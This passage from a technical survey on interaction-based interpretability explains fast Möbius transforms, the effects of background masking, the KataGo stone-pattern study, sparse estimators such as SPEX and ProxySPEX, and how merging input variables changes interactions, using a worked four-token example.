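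| {1} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {4} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| {1,3} | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| {1,4} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| {2,3} | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| {2,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,4} | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
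| {1,3,4} | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {2,3,4} | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the "rain" pass subtracts the entry for {2,3,4}, so 1.7 becomes 1.7 − (−0.9) = 2.6. The "cats" pass subtracts the updated entry for {1,2,4}, giving 2.6 − 0.8 = 1.8. The "-ing" pass subtracts 1.0, the entry for {1,3,4}, and the "dogs" pass subtracts 0, the entry for {1,2,3}, leaving 0.8.

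The signs match the definition because each output v(L) contributes exactly once to the entry for a larger set S containing L. Each variable in S that is missing from L is added only in that variable's own pass, and each addition multiplies v(L) by −1, so its final sign is (−1)^(|S|−|L|).

The fast method takes 32 subtractions in the example, while the direct method takes 65 additions and subtractions. With ten variables the counts are 5,120 and 58,025, and with twenty the direct method needs about 332 times as many operations. Kennes and Smets also showed that, for the reverse calculation from interactions to outputs, no method that adds up table entries in stages can use fewer additions. For OR interactions, one fills the starting table with v(N∖L) instead of v(L), runs the same passes and reverses the signs.

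None of this reduces the number of model runs, because filling the table requires all 2ⁿ outputs. The only way to need fewer runs is to compute a smaller table.

### Fitting the analysis to a budget

Dividing the input into coarser units reduces n. Joining variables in pairs halves n, which reduces the number of runs to its square root. This helps a great deal with 25 blocks but not enough with 196 patches. Merging the patches into squares of four leaves 49 variables and 5.6 × 10¹⁴ masks, which would take about 18,000 years at 1,000 masks per second. Getting down to 14 variables, and so 16,384 masks, requires each variable to cover 14 patches. Merging also changes which interactions can appear.

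Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach for long texts in their fine-tuning study of May 2026, which comes from the same research group as most of the work described so far. They argue that the variables can be words, phrases or even sentences instead of tokens, depending on the purpose of the analysis, and that this largely removes the problem of sequence length. Testing every subset of tokens in a 300-token prompt is infeasible, but if the prompt has ten sentences, testing every subset of sentences takes only 1,024 runs. The condition about purpose is important because the sentence-level result may not answer the original question.

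They also argue for analysing only a few variables. They write that language models usually rely on a small number of salient pieces of text, so fewer than ten are often enough to capture how a model reaches its output. As with randomly drawn patches, this is easier to accept for the averages over many inputs that they studied than for a list of the concepts behind one answer. A close match between the interactions and the masked outputs cannot support the claim, because universal matching holds for any ten variables, even if all ten are commas. A better check is to mask everything except the chosen pieces and see how much of the original output remains. In the running example, keeping only "rain" and "cats" gives an output of 1.2, compared with the original 1.7.

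A third option is to cap the order, which means computing only the interactions of up to, say, three variables. Every subset of a small set is also small, so the number of model runs equals the number of sets within the cap. For 196 patches, this gives:

- 19,307 sets up to order 2
- about 1.26 million up to order 3
- about 61 million up to order 4

A cap of three is therefore affordable for a handful of images. The arithmetic is no obstacle either. The subtraction rule for a set refers only to smaller sets, so, as Björklund and colleagues point out for their algorithm, one can stop before the larger sets whose values one does not need. For order 3 this leaves about 3.7 million subtractions. (A different shortcut, which *Advances in exact Bayesian structure discovery in Bayesian networks* (2012) describes for sums cut off at size k, takes time proportional to k·2ⁿ, so it still goes through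 every subset.)

Calculating an order-3 interaction uses only masked images with at most three of the 196 patches visible. If a network needs twenty patches to recognise a dog, its output barely changes across these images, and all 1.26 million effects will be close to zero. A full analysis would give the same values for the same sets, but it would also include the higher-order interactions that account for the network recognising the dog. Without them, the effects can sum to far less than the output on the real photograph. In the running example, a cap at order 2 or 3 leaves out the interaction of all four tokens, so the sum for the whole phrase is 0.9 instead of 1.7.

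*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes an index that caps the order without losing part of the output. The index divides each larger interaction equally among its subsets of the maximum size. With a maximum of two, the 0.8 for all four tokens is split among the six possible pairs, about 0.13 each, so the pair "rain" and "cats" receives 1.13 and the total is 1.7 again. However, a pair's score now includes effects that also depend on other tokens, and computing the exact score again requires every mask.

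A researcher can also mask at most three patches at a time by assigning the whole output to OR interactions and capping their order at three, because the OR formula masks the patches in the set and keeps everything else. The number of runs is the same, and the inputs look almost like the original photograph. But if the network can recognise the dog from the remaining patches, masking three may not change the output. The effects also mean something different, because they now depend on everything that stays visible.

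### What a fixed background does to the effects

Call the analysed variables A and the rest of the input, which stays visible, B. The researcher measures v(L ∪ B) for every subset L of A, and computes the effect of a set S as

J(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L ∪ B).

To see how J(S) relates to the interactions of a full analysis, use universal matching. It makes v(L ∪ B) the sum of I over all subsets of L ∪ B. Each of these subsets consists of a part R inside L and a part T inside B, so

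v(L ∪ B) = Σ_{R ⊆ L} [ Σ_{T ⊆ B} I(R ∪ T) ].

The sums in the square brackets, one for each set R, therefore add up to the measured output on every masked version. Only one list of effects can do that, so the bracket for S must be the measured effect:

J(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ B} I(S ∪ T).

The measured effect of S is its own interaction plus every interaction it forms with any set of background variables. If the researcher instead masks the background in every run, the measured outputs are v(L) and the effect is just I(S).

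Two papers give the same result in other forms. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) defines the interaction of S "in the presence of T", for any set T of other variables, with I(S) as the case where T is empty. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) lists a version for one variable, in which I(S ∪ {i}) equals the effect of S when i is always present minus its effect when i is always absent.

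Suppose we can afford only two variables in the running example and choose "rain" and "cats". "-ing" and "dogs" then form the background.

| Set | Effect with {2,4} visible | Effect with {2,4} masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| {1} "rain" | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.2 |
| {3} "cats" | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.7 | 1.2 |

With the background visible, "cats" appears to count strongly against heavy rain. In the full analysis it has no effect of its own, and the −0.9 belongs to its pair with "-ing". The interaction of all four tokens likewise becomes part of an order-2 effect. A reader can't detect this from the results, because the effects match the output exactly on all four masked versions. With the background masked, the three effects are the same as in the full analysis, but they add up to 1.2 and leave out what "-ing" and "dogs" contribute to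 the phrase.

The table for the fast transform already contained all these numbers. After the passes for "rain" and "cats", the rows {1,2,4}, {2,3,4} and {1,2,3,4} hold 0.8, −0.9 and 1.8, and the rows {1}, {3} and {1,3} hold 0.2, 0 and 1.0. At that stage, each row gives the effect of its analysed members with its other members visible as background.

Changing the selection of variables also changes the effects. If we add "-ing" to the analysed variables and keep only "dogs" as visible background, the effect of "rain" with "cats" drops from 1.8 to 1.0, and a new effect of 0.8 appears for "rain", "-ing" and "cats". Both analyses are valid, but they describe the same model against different backgrounds, so a researcher who analyses several selections of ten variables cannot simply pool the resulting lists of effects.

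Redundant information can disappear from the analysis. In the film review, "boring" and "disappointing" have AND effects of −1 each and +1 as a pair. If "boring" is an input variable and "disappointing" stays visible, the measured effect of "boring" is −1 + 1 = 0. The word would appear to have no effect, although it would make the review negative on its own. Leaving the background visible is especially risky for long documents because they often state a point more than once.

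Some measures average over all backgrounds instead of choosing one. The Banzhaf interaction, one of the two that *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* approximates, gives each background the same weight. For "rain" and "cats" there are four backgrounds: neither of the other tokens, "-ing" alone, "dogs" alone, or both. The effects are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.8, with an average of 1.2. The interaction of all four tokens can also be calculated from these values, as 1.8 − 1.0 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 0.8, using a relation from a proof in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. But an exact average over backgrounds needs the model's output on all 2ⁿ masks, which the small selection was meant to avoid.

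Whether to keep the background visible or mask it depends on the question. Keeping it visible gives the model inputs closer to those it was trained on, and suits a question about what the chosen words do in this particular text. Masking it gives effects that belong to the chosen variables alone, but in a long text it leaves ten words among hundreds of placeholders. Doing both only doubles the number of model runs, to 2,048 for ten variables. The difference between the two results is the part of each effect that depends on the background: 0.6 for "rain", −0.9 for "cats" and 0.8 for the pair. A large difference proves that the background matters, but a small one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since positive and negative interactions with the background can cancel.

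### Ten stones on a Go board

Zhou and colleagues faced this problem in a study of KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than the best human players. They wanted to identify the patterns of stones KataGo had learned so that people could learn from them. They treated each stone on the board as an input variable and masked it by removing it. The output was the log odds of a win for White, estimated by the part of KataGo that judges positions.

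Zheng and colleagues, who used the same set-up, had KataGo play 40 moves against itself. If no stones are captured, 40 are on the board, and testing every subset would take about 1.1 trillion runs. Professional Go players therefore selected ten stones, five white and five black, and the others stayed on the board in every run.

By the formula above, with 30 background stones, the reported effect of any set of analysed stones is a sum of 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible interactions, one for each set of background stones. A pattern listed as three stones may therefore depend on a fourth or fifth that nobody analysed. Zhou and colleagues consider patterns of few stones the useful ones to teach, because they can recur in other games, while patterns of many stones tend to be peculiar to one position. But they count only the analysed stones. If a three-stone effect comes mostly from interactions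 with the background, it need not recur on a board where the same three stones have different neighbours.

Leaving the other stones in place still makes sense, because ten stones from the middle of a game on an otherwise empty board would form a position that hardly ever arises in play. The balance between the two colours also matters. KataGo learned from games in which the two sides have similar numbers of stones, and Zhou and colleagues found that its score levels off when one side has many more. This levelling off produced strong interactions among many stones that had little to do with patterns on the board. Choosing five stones of each colour preserves the original position's balance when all ten are removed, but removing only some of them can shift the balance by as many as five stones.

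To correct for this, Zhou and colleagues subtracted a fitted offset from each output, with one value for each possible difference between the numbers of white and black stones. This made the high-order interactions much weaker, but it also changed the quantity being explained, because the interactions now add up to the corrected score instead of KataGo's own.

Having players choose the ten stones also limits which patterns can be found. A major aim was to discover patterns beyond human understanding, but the players might leave out a stone that seems unimportant to them and yet strongly affects KataGo's output. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that KataGo may not evaluate the board as people do, so they took some candidate patterns from the strongest interactions instead of from the players. Those interactions still involved only the ten stones that the players had picked.

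The professionals could explain only some of the results. In one position, they were puzzled that KataGo's score for a group of three stones favoured White (1.00), while a group that shared two of those stones favoured Black (−1.15). Such results might be real discoveries, or they might come from background stones, whose interactions with each group are part of its score. A follow-up could remove a few nearby background stones and repeat the 1,024 runs. If the scores changed a lot, the pattern would involve more than three stones.

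### What a paper needs to report

A reader can interpret a list of interactions only if the paper states how many units the whole input has, which of them it analysed, who or what chose them, and whether the others stayed visible or were masked. One sentence is enough for the two-variable analysis above: "rain" and "cats" were the variables, chosen by hand from four tokens, and the other two, "-ing" and "dogs", stayed visible, as did "and". Without knowing which words stayed visible, a reader cannot tell whether the −0.9 for "cats" comes from the word itself or from its combination with other words.

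The list should come with the model's outputs on the original input, on the background alone, and on an input with everything masked. When the background is visible, the analysis does not include the fully masked input, so that output requires one extra run. If a classifier gives a log odds of 6 for the full photograph and 5 for the background alone, the interactions explain a change of 1, however well they fit. The report should state this before it describes the strongest concept.

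When the background variables stay visible, an "order 2" interaction involves two analysed variables and possibly any number of background ones. A paper claiming that a model relies mostly on simple interactions should therefore either mask the background or test how much the effects change when the background changes. If the paper caps the order, it should report the cap and the difference between the sum of the reported effects and the actual output. In the running example, with a cap at order 3, that difference is 0.8. If the paper adjusts the outputs first, as the Go study does, it should report the size of the adjustment.

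Comparisons should use the same background for both results. If one study of a model leaves "-ing" visible and another masks it, the first could find that "cats" counts against heavy rain and the second that it has no effect, even though both measured the model correctly.

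## Finding interactions among hundreds of variables without testing every subset

Researchers can avoid grouping inputs into coarse units or holding many of them fixed if the model is sparse, meaning that nearly all of its interactions are close to zero. An algorithm can then find the few large interactions from thousands of well-chosen masked inputs. Every word of a long text can be an input variable, so researchers don't have to pick ten words and decide whether to include "not".

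### The Sparse Möbius Transform

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Sparse Möbius Transform, an algorithm that finds interactions without testing every subset of variables. In its simplest form, it varies a few variables and leaves the others visible, so each measured effect is a sum of several interactions. If few interactions are non-zero, many of these sums contain only one non-zero interaction, which the algorithm can identify with a few extra runs of the network.

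In the "raining cats and dogs" example, varying "rain" and "cats" with "-ing" and "dogs" visible gave effects of 0.8 for "rain", −0.9 for "cats" and 1.8 for the pair. Repeating the runs with "-ing" masked reduces the effect of "cats" to 0, so all of that effect depends on "-ing". Masking "dogs" instead leaves it at −0.9, so the effect must be the interaction of "-ing" and "cats". The other two effects are mixtures, because masking "-ing" removes only part of each.

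Next, we vary "-ing" and "dogs" while "rain" and "cats" stay visible. This gives 1.2 for the empty set, −0.3 for "-ing", 0 for "dogs" and 0.8 for the pair. The 0.8 disappears if we mask either "rain" or "cats", so it belongs to all four tokens. Subtracting it from the earlier 1.8 leaves 1.0 for "rain" and "cats". Subtracting the known −0.9 from −0.3 leaves 0.6 for "rain" and "-ing", and subtracting 1.0 from 1.2 leaves 0.2 for "rain". This procedure, called peeling, has recovered all five interactions.

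The method used 15 of the 16 masked versions, so it saved almost nothing. In a six-word example by Kang and colleagues, it needs 56 runs instead of 64. It saves more on longer inputs, because the number of runs needed to find K non-zero interactions among n variables grows in proportion to K times n, or O(Kn). In simulations with 100 interactions among 1,000 variables, the method recovered all of them from roughly 100,000 runs.

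If no interaction has more than t variables, O(Kt log n) runs are enough. The algorithm needs fewer runs because it uses group testing, masking background variables in overlapping groups rather than one at a time to find which ones matter. With t = 5 and n = 1,000, the factor of 1,000 in the first formula shrinks to t log₂ n, or about 50, ignoring constants.

Both results assume that the interactions are placed at random. The O(Kn) result assumes that every subset is equally likely, but with 1,000 variables, a random subset has about 500 members, far too many for a readable concept. The O(Kt log n) result assumes random sets of at most t variables. This is closer to language, but real interactions overlap, as in the running example, where four of the five contain "rain". Kang and colleagues acknowledge that words in strong pairs are also likely to appear together in strong triples.

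They tested sparsity on three models with about 20 variables each, few enough to compute every interaction. A few thousand of the roughly one million interactions reproduced the outputs almost perfectly. The many small interactions that remain act as noise, as does any random error in the outputs. The paper includes a version of the algorithm that tolerates noise, but its proof assumes equally strong noise in every measured effect. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, reports that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because AND interactions amplify noise.

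### How SPEX works

SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) avoids this problem by searching for a different kind of coefficient. It writes the model's output as

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S∩T|) F(T),

where the sum runs over all sets T of variables. The sign is plus if S keeps an even number of the variables in T, and minus if it keeps an odd number. Mathematicians call this the parity basis and F(T) a Fourier coefficient. To compute F(T) exactly, one multiplies each of the 2ⁿ outputs by its sign and takes the average. Random errors shrink in an average, whereas they accumulate in the sum that defines an AND interaction.

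In the running example, the five largest parity coefficients by size are −0.55 for "rain", 0.325 for the empty set, 0.30 for "rain" and "cats", 0.20 for "rain" and "-ing", and −0.175 for "-ing" and "cats". The other eleven are also non-zero, but none exceeds 0.075 in size. Most of them come from the interaction of all four tokens, which adds or subtracts 0.8/16 = 0.05 in each of the sixteen coefficients.

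SPEX gives each variable a random code of b bits and runs the model on 2ᵇ masks built from these codes. A small Fourier transform turns the outputs into 2ᵇ sums of coefficients. Each of the 2ⁿ coefficients falls into exactly one sum, determined by the codes of its variables. With b = 8 there are 256 sums, so if only a few dozen coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.

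**Identifying a coefficient.** To find out which coefficient a sum contains, SPEX repeats the runs with some variables flipped, so masks that kept those variables now hide them and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of flipped variables. Suppose a sum contains only the 0.30 for "rain" and "cats". Flipping "rain" changes the sum to −0.30, while flipping "dogs" leaves it at 0.30. Flipping each variable separately would reveal the whole set but take n repetitions.

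SPEX instead flips about t log₂ n groups of variables, chosen with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. The resulting signs work like the check digits of a message, and a standard decoding algorithm uses them to calculate which variables are in the set, without searching through subsets. Small coefficients in the same sum can make some signs wrong. Basic decoding is certain to succeed if the number of variables in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, it is certain to recover a pair despite three wrong signs, but a set of five variables only if every sign is right. SPEX also uses a refined decoder that can tolerate more errors because it takes into account how clear each sign is.

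The algorithm performs these steps with C = 3 independent sets of random codes. When it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum that contains it, across all three sets. This subtraction, called peeling, may leave another coefficient alone in its sum. The algorithm stops when it can't decode any more coefficients.

**Converting back.** The recovered coefficients form a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the model's output for any mask. The AND interactions of the surrogate are

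I(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ_{T ⊇ S} F(T).

For "rain" and "cats", with all the coefficients known exactly, this gives the correct value, 4 × (0.30 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05) = 1.0. The factor of 2^|S| also multiplies errors, so an error of 0.01 in one coefficient of order 5 changes the corresponding AND interaction by 0.32.

### How many runs SPEX needs

Kang and colleagues give the number of model runs as approximately C·2ᵇ·t·log n. The logarithm has base 2 because a BCH code has length 2ᵐ − 1 and needs at most m·t check digits. For 1,000 variables, with C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, the formula gives about 38,270 runs.

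SPEX actually needs 43,008 runs for 1,000 variables. A code of length 1,023 has 50 check digits and can handle only 973 variables, so SPEX has to use the next length, 2,047, which has 55 check digits. The check digits and the unflipped masks together require 56 rounds of 3 × 256 runs. The same number of runs is enough for any input of up to 1,992 variables.

At a hypothetical rate of 1,000 runs per second, this takes 43 seconds, while testing every subset of just 25 variables takes nine hours. SPEX has no advantage for short inputs. With b = 8, testing every subset takes fewer runs for up to 14 variables. For ten variables, exhaustive testing takes 1,024 runs, while SPEX would take 16,128.

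### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three collections of text. The first had 160 film reviews, and the output was a small classifier's score for "positive". The second had 100 examples from DROP, a set of reading questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The third had 100 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For the two question sets, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered the questions, and the output measured how likely the model was to give its original answer again. The variables were words in the reviews and DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA.

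For each input, the researchers drew 10,000 random masks and calculated R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate predicts. They call this faithfulness. The table compares SPEX with the best method that scores variables only individually and, where feasible, with the best method that lists every interaction up to some order.

| Input | Variables | SPEX | Single-variable | All interactions up to an order |
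| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews (words) | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) |
| Reviews (words) | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | – |
| Reviews (words) | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP (words) | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) |
| DROP (words) | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 (order 4) |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) |
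| HotpotQA (sentences) | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 (order 2) |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

The paper reports a gain of up to 20 per cent over single-variable methods on long inputs. That matches the result for the longest reviews, where the score rises from 0.59 to 0.71, but across all groups of inputs with 64 or more variables, the gain ranges from 0.04 to 0.24. In two of the HotpotQA groups, the exhaustive methods did slightly better than SPEX.

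For reviews, the average number of coefficients SPEX found fell from 370 in the shortest group to 82 in the longest, far fewer than the number of words in the longest reviews. R² also fell, so the lower count probably reflects what SPEX could detect more than what the classifier used.

HotpotQA also includes human labels for the sentences a person needs to answer each question. The ten strongest interactions from SPEX contained a larger share of labelled sentences than those from the exhaustive methods. In one text of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest order-3 interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. However, the labels do not show which sentences the model combines.

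Three collections are also a narrow basis for a general method. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose that interpretability methods should pass tests on at least dozens of tasks. They count SPEX, which Yu co-authored, among the methods that struggle to meet parts of this standard.

### ProxySPEX: fewer runs

Tens of thousands of runs still take a lot of computation for a large language model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by using another regularity. When a set of variables has a large parity coefficient, its subsets tend to have large ones too. They ranked the coefficients by size for 20 inputs from a film review task and 20 from an image captioning task. For sets with coefficients among the largest, on average more than 80 per cent of the subsets formed by removing one variable also had coefficients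 among the largest.

Some of this nesting comes from the choice of basis, so a model's AND interactions may not be nested in the same way. A single AND interaction of order d contributes equally to the parity coefficients of all 2ᵈ subsets of its variables. In the running example, the four-token interaction creates a parity coefficient for every set of three tokens, although no set of three has an AND interaction.

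ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Each of these small decision trees corrects the errors of the ones before it. A tree that checks for "rain" and then for "cats" can represent an interaction between the two, so trees suit nested effects. The algorithm then calculates the trees' parity coefficients exactly, without running the model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the review and captioning tasks. Butler and colleagues also give a formula for converting these coefficients into OR interactions.

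ProxySPEX used α·n·log₂ n runs, with α between 2 and 8. For a review of 300 words, that is about 4,900 to 19,700 runs, compared with 35,328 for SPEX with b = 8. The tests covered reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 variables, of which 48 were image patches and the rest words. On 1,000 test masks per input, the surrogate was about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than a single-variable method. In the review and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

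The method works poorly when a set of variables has a large coefficient but none of its subsets do. Butler and colleagues showed this with artificial functions built from ten random sets of five variables, where each set contributed only its own parity coefficient. In such a function, a set's contribution changes sign each time one more of its variables appears. AND interactions do not behave this way, so the failure may matter little for finding concepts in text.

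### Two successors from 2026

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* identifies two weaknesses in ProxySPEX. First, calculating parity coefficients becomes very slow for deep trees, so ProxySPEX has to discard many of the coefficients. Second, its results describe the trees instead of the model. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, calculates interactions directly from the trees, which is much faster. It can also estimate interactions in the trees' errors and add them as a correction.

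Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and it remained usable with more than 1,000 variables. The correction helps mainly with fewer than 30 variables. For larger inputs, finding interactions of order k among n variables should use far more than n^(k−1) masks, or far more than a million for triples among 1,000 variables. The results therefore still describe the trees at the scale where sparse methods are most useful. The errors were also measured on Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, which average over backgrounds, so they do not show how accurate individual AND interactions are.

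*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) returns to searching for AND interactions directly, because representing one of order d takes 2ᵈ parity coefficients. The algorithm chooses each mask after seeing the earlier outputs. It masks a group of variables and measures the total effect of all interactions involving that group. If the total is zero, it discards those interactions; otherwise, it splits them further. Finding s interactions of order at most d takes O(sd log(n/d)) runs, even if the interactions are not placed at random.

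The proof requires that all the other interactions are exactly zero and that no group of the non-zero ones adds up to zero. Redundant text breaks the second condition. In the film review, the effects of "boring" and of its pair with "disappointing" cancel, so the algorithm would discard both and report only "disappointing". The experiments reconstructed digital-circuit and metabolic networks in simulation and did not involve neural networks.

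### When a good fit gives the wrong interactions

Exact extraction matches the model on every mask, but SPEX and ProxySPEX check their surrogates only on random masks, where a high R² can hide serious errors. If we keep only the five largest parity coefficients of the running example, the surrogate has an R² of 0.94 over all sixteen masks. But it misses the interaction of all four tokens, which is 0.8 in the model, and gives "cats" an effect of −0.25 that the model does not have. For the complete phrase, the surrogate predicts 1.2, while the model outputs 1.7.

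The four-token interaction affects only one random mask in sixteen, so missing it has little effect on the test results. In general, an AND interaction of order k is active in one random mask out of 2ᵏ. One of order 10 would affect only about ten of the 10,000 masks used to test SPEX. Random masks of a 1,000-word text also nearly always keep between 450 and 550 words, so the tests provide little evidence of how accurate the surrogate is on the complete text. An easy extra check is to run the model once on the original input and compare its output with the surrogate's prediction.

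The AND interaction between "rain" and "cats" is defined using only outputs with every other variable masked, and random masks of a long text practically never include these cases. Random masks do measure the Banzhaf interaction well, because it averages the interaction over all ways of masking the other variables. For a set T of k variables, it equals (−2)ᵏ F(T). This is why the truncated surrogate gives "rain" and "cats" an AND interaction of 1.2, which is their Banzhaf interaction, instead of the true value of 1.0.

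Once an algorithm has proposed a set of k variables, a researcher can check it by computing its exact AND interaction, which takes only 2ᵏ runs of the network. Checking twenty sets of up to five variables takes at most 640 runs. This catches false or distorted effects, but not interactions that the algorithm missed.

### The units still have to be chosen

How sparse the interactions are depends on the input units. A feature spread over hundreds of pixels far exceeds the t = 5 used in SPEX, but it might fit within a single patch. Kang and colleagues divided the photograph in their image example into a 6 × 8 grid. They also warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse.

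In their fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues also recommend the Sparse Möbius Transform, SPEX and ProxySPEX as practical ways to analyse large models. Sparse methods make fine units computationally feasible, but the SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments fixed the unit for each dataset in advance. Their faithfulness scores don't show whether words or sentences are better units, because changing the unit also changes the masked inputs for which the surrogate must predict the model's output.

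One of the SPEX case studies shows how using words or sentences as variables can affect what an explanation reveals. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a language model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. With words as variables, SPEX found that two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. These are key words in the familiar puzzle, which suggests that the model was responding to the original version. The words come from different sentences, so with sentences as variables the same effect could appear only as an interaction between whole sentences, and the result would not single out the familiar wording.

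## What merging variables does to the interactions

When a researcher uses sentences instead of words as input variables, all the words of a sentence merge into one variable, and every mask keeps or removes them together. Anyone who knows the interactions between the words can calculate those between the sentences exactly, without running the model again.

### The merging formula

A partition P divides the input variables into non-overlapping blocks, each treated as one variable. In the "raining cats and dogs" example, merging "rain" and "-ing" gives the block A = {1,2} for "raining", while "cats" and "dogs" remain blocks of one variable each. For a set of blocks R, the coarse output v_P(R) is the model's output when every variable in those blocks keeps its value and all the others take their baselines.

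Game theorists call v_P a quotient game. The idea goes back to Guillermo Owen's 1977 study of games whose players belong to unions. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (Gonçalves-Dosantos and Alonso-Meijide, 2024) defines it as the game in which the unions act as players, and a set of unions earns what all the players in those unions would earn together. When only one group merges, as here, *Bi-capacities* (2007) calls it a "reduced game".

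The coarse interactions follow from universal matching. Say that a set of variables S touches a block if it contains at least one variable from that block. The output v_P(R) is the sum of I(S) over all sets S that lie inside the blocks of R, and these are the sets that touch no other block. Sorting them by the blocks they touch gives

v_P(R) = Σ_{Q ⊆ R} [ Σ_{S touches exactly Q} I(S) ].

The sums in square brackets, one for each set of blocks Q, therefore add up to the model's output on every coarse mask. Only one list of AND effects can do this. As the recursion in *Beyond Shapley Values*, by Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), shows, the outputs fix the effects one after another, starting with the empty set. Each bracket must therefore be the coarse interaction:

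I_P(Q) = Σ_{S touches exactly Q} I(S).

For the partition into "raining", "cats" and "dogs", the formula gives the following effects.

| Coarse set | Fine sets that touch exactly these blocks | Coarse effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {A} | {1}: 0.2, {2}: 0, {1,2}: 0.6 | 0.8 |
| {3} | {3}: 0 | 0 |
| {4} | {4}: 0 | 0 |
| {A,3} | {1,3}: 1.0, {2,3}: −0.9, {1,2,3}: 0 | 0.1 |
| {A,4} | {1,4}: 0, {2,4}: 0, {1,2,4}: 0 | 0 |
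| {3,4} | {3,4}: 0 | 0 |
| {A,3,4} | {1,3,4}: 0, {2,3,4}: 0, {1,2,3,4}: 0.8 | 0.8 |

The total is still 1.7, the output on the whole phrase. Calculating the effects directly from the coarse outputs gives the same result. For "raining" and "cats", the effect is v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2}) − v({3}) + v(∅) = 0.9 − 0.8 − 0 + 0 = 0.1.

*Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) gives the same formula for dividends, but its printed condition requires only that S touch every block in Q, when S must touch exactly those blocks and no others. Taken literally, the printed condition would give "raining" an effect of 1.7, because all five non-zero interactions contain "rain" or "-ing".

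In their paper on the Sparse Möbius Transform, Kang and colleagues prove a more general version of the merging formula. Their lemma uses a table with one row per group and one column per variable, with a 1 wherever a variable belongs to a group. If every variable belongs to exactly one group, the lemma reduces to the merging formula. The lemma also covers the effects of a visible fixed background, because variables that belong to no group stay visible in every masked version. Groups may overlap, in which case masking either group masks the variables they share.

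*Galois Connections in Persistent Homology* (2022) restates a still more general theorem, named after the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, that applies to any two ordered collections with a suitable pair of maps between them. Here one map takes a set of variables to the blocks that contain at least one of them, and the other takes a set of blocks to all the variables in them. None of these proofs depends on how a neural network works, so the merging formula holds for every model and every partition.

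Merging tokens into words and then words into phrases gives the same interactions as merging tokens directly into phrases. There are 115,975 ways to partition ten variables, and a researcher who has stored the model's outputs on all 1,024 masks can calculate the interactions for every partition from them.

### What can happen to an interaction

The interaction of all four tokens becomes an interaction of three words and keeps its effect of 0.8, because no other set with a non-zero effect touches the same three blocks. An interaction made up only of unmerged variables always keeps its effect, since no other set touches exactly those blocks.

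**Absorption.** The 0.6 interaction between "rain" and "-ing" lies entirely inside the new block, so it is added to the 0.2 for "rain" to give "raining" a single-variable effect of 0.8. A reader of the word-level list cannot tell that most of this effect needs both parts of the word.

**Cancellation.** The interaction between "rain" and "cats" has an effect of 1.0, and the interaction between "-ing" and "cats" has an effect of −0.9. These are the two strongest interactions between the tokens, but together they leave an effect of only 0.1 between "raining" and "cats". If they cancelled exactly, the word-level analysis would show neither interaction.

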